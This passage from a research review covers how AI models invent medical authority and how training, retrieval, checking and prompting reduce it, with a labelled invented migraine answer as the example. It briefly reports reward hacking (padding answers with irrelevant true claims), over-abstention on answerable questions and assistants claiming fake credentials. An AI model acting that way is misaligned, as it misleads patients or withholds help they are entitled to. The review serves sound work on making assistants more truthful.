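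Even self-evaluation's lead is less impressive than it looks, because hallucination rates differed so much between the three question sets that a method could get a good overall AUC partly by telling the sets apart. The rate was 93% on the TruthfulQA questions, 74% on questions that people had typed into Google and 2.5% on multiple-choice science questions. On the Google questions alone, which most resemble ordinary use, self-evaluation's AUC was only 0.555. This is unsurprising, since a model that lacks a fact has no good basis for checking its own answer.

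### The HalluScoring competition

HalluScoring 2026, a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, tested detectors from thirteen teams that had no access to search tools. One task used new questions, and another used answers from models that had not contributed to the training data. The best AUC was 0.77 on both tasks.

The winner of the first task scored 0.94 on the development set, which teams used to refine their systems, and 0.77 on the hidden test. Alansari and colleagues point out that the hidden test was harder, because all of its questions came from a collection chosen to provoke hallucinations. The drop therefore does not show how much the system had adapted to familiar questions. The winner combined three Arabic text classifiers, but the organisers' version of one of them scored 0.76 alone. With only 1,030 test answers, the 0.01 difference could easily be due to chance.

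Two further tasks required systems to detect a hallucination and then choose the right answer from six options. The leading system asked the same model which option was true and which option the answer matched, and reported a hallucination if the two choices differed. Most systems did better if they could see the options before judging the answer, with an average gain of about 4 points out of 100 on Islamic knowledge and 10 on general knowledge. The options make the task easier by narrowing down the possible right answers, but a reader of the migraine answer would have no such list.

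### Checking the migraine answer

Nobody has run these methods on the invented migraine answer, so the table gives likely results based on how each one works. These results assume that the detector model has no search tool.

| Claim | Repeated sampling | Probe | Reference lookup | Detector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I have treated migraine for 20 years" | Perhaps | Unlikely | No | Perhaps |
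| 2. Take 400 mg of magnesium a day | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Dr Marsh is the authority | Likely | Likely | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 4. Her trial found 43% fewer attacks | Likely | Likely | Likely | Perhaps |
| 5. Experts agree that it is safe with every other medicine | Only if answers vary | Unlikely | No | Perhaps |

Claim 4 is the easiest to catch. A lookup can search the journal's 2019 issues for Marsh's name, although a checker that relies on titles would fail because the answer gives none. The percentage would probably change between samples, and a probe might flag the invented details. To test claim 3 by sampling, the question would have to be who the authority on magnesium is, because a question that named Dr Marsh would supply the invented doctor. A lookup could find that nobody called Helena Marsh has published on migraine, but that would not prove that she does not exist.

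Repeated sampling could catch claim 1 if other answers gave a different number of years or no career. It would probably fail if the company had given the assistant the role of a neurologist. Llama 4 Scout rarely dropped its role as a neurosurgeon, so asking again would mostly have produced the same story. Software would do better here with a simple rule that flags any statement in which an assistant claims patients, a medical licence or years in practice, unless the user had asked for fiction.

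All four methods would probably pass claim 2. That is reasonable for the dose, which is close to ordinary advice, but none of the methods is designed to detect the missing caution about supervision. Claim 5 is the most dangerous of the five and one of the hardest to catch. It has no invented name for a probe to flag and no reference to look up, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample. A detector model could detect the error if it had learned about magnesium and antibiotics. Otherwise, somebody has to search for the claim itself, and the warning on the US Office of Dietary Supplements' website would be enough to refute it.

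## How hallucinated authority is reduced

Developers can train a model to indicate when it lacks information, give it a search tool so that it can cite real pages, or check its answers before users see them. Most of the experiments below used small open models or models that have since been replaced, so they are better evidence of how each method works than of error rates in the leading assistants of late 2026.

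### Rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward with three levels. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1 point. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If a right answer is rewarded with 1, a wrong one with −1 and abstaining with 0, the model does better to abstain when its probability of being right, p, is below 50%. If abstaining is instead given a positive reward, a, the break-even probability rises to (1 + a)/2. When a is 0.5, for example, an answer has to be at least 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose confidence targets for tests that follow the same principle.

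During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every response except a correct answer scores −1, the model learns nothing from a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, because both score the same. With three reward levels, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one, so the abstention in this group becomes more likely. It would become less likely if the other response were correct.

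Wei and colleagues trained two small models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are the average results without a search tool:

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
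| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This comes close to testing a change in grading alone, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention and increased errors, while the three-level reward increased abstention and reduced errors. Llama's share of right answers fell by about one percentage point. Qwen's fell by four points, a loss of nearly a fifth of its right answers, and it declined to answer more than two-thirds of the questions.

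Training on example answers can do more harm, making a model decline questions it could previously answer. In the same study, researchers used a method called R-Tuning, which labels the questions a model cannot answer "I don't know" and trains the model on the results. On primary-school mathematics problems, the trained model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, whereas it had solved 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6%.

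*KARL* (2026) describes a related failure in reinforcement learning, an "abstention trap" that models fall into early in training. Its method adjusts the reward to what the model knows. On questions people typed into Google, the paper reports 38.6% less hallucination for Llama 3.1 and 20.3% less for Qwen2.5, with slightly higher accuracy for both.

### Setting how often a model abstains

A medical service might want a model to abstain more often than a quiz app would, and a developer could in principle arrange this by changing the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues found that abstentions on one benchmark rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7% as they raised the reward from −0.5 to 0 and then 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that this reward gives direct control over how often a model abstains.

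Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that the same three rewards had a weaker effect. They tested three models on three sets of questions, and in eight of the nine combinations the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the rewards. A lower reward for abstaining did not always make the model answer more questions. *TruthRL* reports its figures for only one model and one benchmark, so the weaker effect may be more typical.

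In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), training search assistants on example answers gave little control over how often they refused. Raising the share of refusals in the examples from 10% to 30% left the assistants' refusal rate at about 11%, while accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.5%.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that trains the model only to answer correctly and then uses a detector, such as a probe, to withhold low-confidence answers. A developer can change the confidence threshold at any time without retraining the model.

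To compare this fairly with abstention training, they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. Otherwise the more cautious system would have an advantage. For example, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a very low hallucination rate, but a model that answers 80% and gets 90% right might do equally well on its most confident 5%.

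At matched rates, an average of 26.0% of the separated system's answers were wrong, compared with 27.4% for models trained with the *TruthRL* reward. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. On the other two models, the separated system did slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions the *TruthRL* models declined wrongly. When they instead used semantic entropy to choose which of the original model's answers to withhold, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. The trained models were therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to withhold, and their advantage over the original came from giving more correct answers.

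### Rewards for long answers

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so a developer has to decide how to reward it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to compare each answer with web pages collected in advance. An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. An admission of ignorance also received 1.

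After this training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions about obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and right answers from about 20% to 18%, with the model abstaining on the other 55.2%.

The score on a general chat quality test stayed nearly the same, at 53.9 compared with 54.7. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the share of supported claims, the score fell to 42.2. The model had learned to raise its reward with true but irrelevant statements and vague generalities.

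The all-or-nothing reward can miss invented experts. An answer that cites Dr Helena Marsh as the authority on magnesium could earn the full reward, because nobody has written about her and so no web page contradicts the claim. The training still reduced unsupported claims, so the model seems to have learned to be more cautious in general.

The reward also doesn't stop a model from abstaining on everything. Chen and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

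Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured what such caution can cost. They gave each question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover, and compared a reward for having no unsupported sentence with one that also gave credit for coverage and relevance:

| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual claims per answer |
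|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen, support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen, combined reward | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek, support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek, combined reward | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

The support-only reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but partly because the models left out things that users needed, which is a serious drawback for medical advice. A checklist for the migraine question could include the missing caution, which a reward for accuracy alone would not encourage a model to mention. Support improved less with the combined reward than with the support-only reward. The combined reward also requires someone to decide what belongs on each checklist, which three language models did in this study.

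Training on preferences between pairs of answers can also account for factual accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary preference training often increased hallucination, while a version that accounted for factual accuracy reduced it. Helpfulness fell slightly in one of the seven models, the one with the largest drop in hallucination.

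### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also give an answer together with its chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term, called the Brier score, is a standard penalty in weather forecasting.

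If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where the average reward is p². The model therefore does best if it chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its actual chance of being right. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 90% gives an average reward of −0.45, while a stated confidence of 20% gives 0.04.

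Both parts of the formula are necessary. With only the squared term, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With a right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy was 63.0%, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and the gap was 3 points.

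The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 21 with the new reward. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new reward. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the smallest gap, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8% before training to 43.8%.

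A single confidence score works better for short answers than for long ones. If the migraine answer came with "confidence: 40%", a reader would not know whether the doubt concerned the dose, the trial or the claim about other medicines.

### How an assistant searches and cites

An assistant with a search tool usually answers in four steps:

1. **Search.** The model writes a query, such as "magnesium migraine prevention dose", and a search engine returns pages.
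2. **Read.** The software splits the pages into passages and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input.
3. **Answer.** The model writes its answer, with the passages now influencing each choice of token.
4. **Cite.** The model puts a marker after a claim, and the software turns the marker into a link to one of the retrieved pages.

Giving a model a search tool largely solves the problem of invented links, because the software can restrict links to pages it has retrieved. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that only 40% to 70% of the web addresses that models of that period gave from memory were valid. GPT-4 with a search tool did not invent addresses.

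However, none of the four steps compares the finished claim with the cited page. An assistant could write that magnesium is safe with every other medicine and link to the US Office of Dietary Supplements, whose page warns about taking it with some antibiotics. The link would work and the source would be excellent, but the citation would be misgrounded. This can happen because the model adds something it learned in training or combines passages incorrectly.

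*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, the 2012 headache guideline exists and supports the claim that magnesium probably works, but it has been retired and is a poor basis for treatment today.

### Measuring whether citations support claims

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations work:

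- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose a new migraine answer makes four claims and has five citations. The claim about the dose has three citations, but only one supports it. The claim about the supplement limit has one, which supports it. The claim about other medicines has one, which contradicts it. The claim that "experts agree" has none. Two of the four claims are supported, so recall is 50%. Two of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 40%.

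An answer can score well on either citation precision or citation recall and badly on the other. If only one of ten claims has a citation, and that citation supports the claim, precision is 100% and recall is 10%.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with SourceCheckup, an automatic checker that splits each answer into statements and compares each statement with the cited sources. Across 800 medical questions, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

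In the earlier version of the study, from 2024, models were asked for answers of only two or three sentences. Longer answers contain more statements, so fewer of them would be fully supported even if the same share of statements were unsupported. The checker in that version agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time, so some of its verdicts were wrong. An unsupported statement can also be true, as the magnesium advice shows.

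Legal research tools have the same weakness. In a 2025 study of commercial tools that search legal databases, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

These figures are probably out of date for the leading systems, and evidence about newer ones is scarce. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) includes 21 publications from a search up to July 2026, and only five were empirical.

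Limiting an assistant to trusted sources does not guarantee better answers. According to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two tools that draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, accused the researchers of bias and flawed methods. The study compared performance on medical questions in general and did not assess whether citations supported the answers.

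Searching can also make a model guess more often. When Wei and colleagues gave the untrained Llama model retrieved passages, it abstained less often, so its right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7% and its wrong answers rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. With retrieved passages and training on the three-level reward, it answered 44.4% of the questions correctly and 18.8% wrongly.

### Checking and rewriting before display

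Software can look up each claim after the model has written its answer and correct the errors before anybody reads it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested this approach on cancer treatment and neurology. Their system works as follows:

1. Retrieve passages from medical guidelines and write an answer.
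2. Split the answer into single claims.
3. Retrieve new passages for each claim and label it true or false.
4. Rewrite the false claims and check them again, up to three times.
5. Rewrite the whole answer with the corrected claims.

Medical experts compared the answers before and after checking. The second column gives the share of false claims that the system found:

| Questions | False claims found | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
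|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to design the system) | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (new questions) | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real patient cases from a hospital tumour board | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

Checking helped more often than it harmed on all four sets, and it helped most on the real patient cases. But on new questions it missed about half of the false claims. The abstract's "an 80% hallucination detection rate" is the best model's result on the questions used to design the system. On the hospital cases, GPT-4o found only 25% of the claims classed as hallucinations rather than other inaccuracies. Only about 1% of the 519 claims were classed as hallucinations, so the 25% is based on a handful of claims.

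The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, which makes it slower and more expensive. A developer could save money by checking only the claims most likely to do harm, such as doses and drug interactions, but the software would first have to identify those claims.

### When the checker shares the writer's errors

In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the answers, split them into claims, judged the claims and corrected them. Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread from one step to the next. For example, the model might read in a guideline that patients tolerate magnesium well and wrongly conclude that magnesium is safe with every other medicine. When it rereads the passage to check the claim, it may make the same mistake and approve the claim.

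Retrieving new passages for each claim reduces this risk, because the second search may find the warning about antibiotics. A new search will not help if the collection contains only headache guidelines that do not mention antibiotics. Using a different model as the checker helps if the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same web text may make many of the same mistakes.

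The problem is worse when the model checks its own answer without looking anything up. Cherif points out that a model without the knowledge to answer correctly is unlikely to find its error by reflection. Even so, this cheaper method did surprisingly well on one benchmark used by Vladika and colleagues, which measures how well answers follow medical guidelines. GPT-4o gained 2.9 points by criticising and revising its own answers and only 1.1 from claim-by-claim checking. The small Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.8 points from self-revision and 4.4 from claim-by-claim checking.

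GPT-4o's result may reflect what the benchmark measures. The benchmark awards points for meeting listed criteria, so a revision that adds a missing recommendation can raise the score without removing any false claims. A small model makes more errors that it cannot correct from its own knowledge, so it gains more from looking up the guidelines.

### Instructions in the prompt

Instructions are cheap, and people can use them with a model they cannot train. Their effects vary:

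**Allowing abstention.** *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing. Given this instruction on 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 6% of cases. This small test of old models gives little evidence of how many correct answers the instruction would suppress in everyday use.

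**Asking for confidence.** Damani and colleagues told a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. This reduced the gap between its confidence and accuracy only from 37 to 34 points, whereas the model trained with the confidence reward had a gap of 3 points. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) also found training more effective than an instruction. At its strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none of the untrained model's outputs when it was given just the instruction.

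**Asking for references** gives the user something to look up, but the references may not exist or may contain errors. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of one GPT-5.0 configuration's references to journal articles were fully verified, compared with 36% of its references to books.

If the assistant has retrieved a page, the developer can require it to quote the sentence that supports each claim. Software can then search the page for those exact words, which catches invented quotations with little computation. This search doesn't check whether the sentence supports the claim, and a genuine sentence can mislead without its context. If the assistant has no page to copy from, asking for quotations may lead it to invent more of them.

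**Asking for a fact-check.** *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* gives a prompt that a patient could use to check an earlier answer. The prompt begins "You're a medical expert" and asks for a verdict, reasons and sources. This professional role could make the verdict sound more authoritative than it is. Giving the model the role of a careful reader with access to the cited pages would avoid this.

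### Natural questions and trap questions

A model may do well on ordinary questions and still accept a false detail in a trap question, or it may learn to reject traps by refusing too many questions. Results on the two types of question therefore need to be reported separately.

The *TruthRL* test questions closest to ordinary use are those that people typed into Google. On these, the three-level reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 49.2% to 30.9% without a search tool, while its right answers stayed at about 44%. The real patient cases in the study by Vladika and colleagues are also natural questions, though specialists rather than patients wrote them.

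Wei and colleagues also tested questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which push a model to choose one of the two options. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from more right answers. Judging by the percentages, the set probably had only about 100 questions. The questions have correct answers, so they don't test whether the model can detect something invented.

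Heydari and Alavi describe a test in which a urology assistant that searched medical sources correctly refused to answer a question about "Aadhises", a disease that does not exist. This is encouraging, but it is only one example.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* included a stress test of 100 questions about common misconceptions. It supplied no context and counted every answer as a hallucination, even though many such questions have well-known correct answers. Without the instruction to abstain, one model answered all 100 and scored 0%. A program that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures whether a model follows an instruction to abstain, but not whether it can tell a trick question from an ordinary one.

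A better test for borrowed authority would give the same model true and false claims attributed to invented experts, before and after training. AuthorityBench already has suitable prompts. A model that improved would question the invented experts without rejecting the true claims.

### Which measures address which form

The table shows estimates of how well each measure would work against the four forms of borrowed authority. The estimates for training and instructions are the least certain, because the experiments mostly counted false answers rather than invented experts or credentials.

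| Measure | Unsupported claim in an expert's tone | Invented or misgrounded source | Invented expert or quotation | Claimed qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | Helps if the model is uncertain | May reduce invented sources | May help | Little effect |
| Reward for honest confidence | Warns the reader | Warns the reader if the number covers the source | Warns the reader if the number covers the expert | Little effect |
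| Search with citations | Helps if the page supports the claim | Prevents invented links but not misgrounded citations | Helps if the model uses the retrieved names and quotations | No effect |
| Checking before display | Helps if the checker finds the right evidence | Helps if the checker opens the cited source | Helps if the checker treats missing evidence as a reason to remove the claim | Needs a separate rule |
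| Instructions | Varies by model | Required quotations make checking easier | Text matching catches invented quotations | Permission to disclose being an AI often helps |

Search supplies a real page, and checking can then show whether it supports the claim. In the migraine answer, using both could replace Dr Marsh with a current guideline, add the caution about dose and remove the claim that magnesium is safe with every other medicine. A model trained to abstain could then report that it had found no reliable figure for the reduction in attacks.

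None of this would necessarily stop an assistant from claiming "I have treated migraine for 20 years", especially if a persona prompt gave it that career. A developer can address the claim more directly by changing that prompt and deleting any professional qualification the assistant claims for itself.
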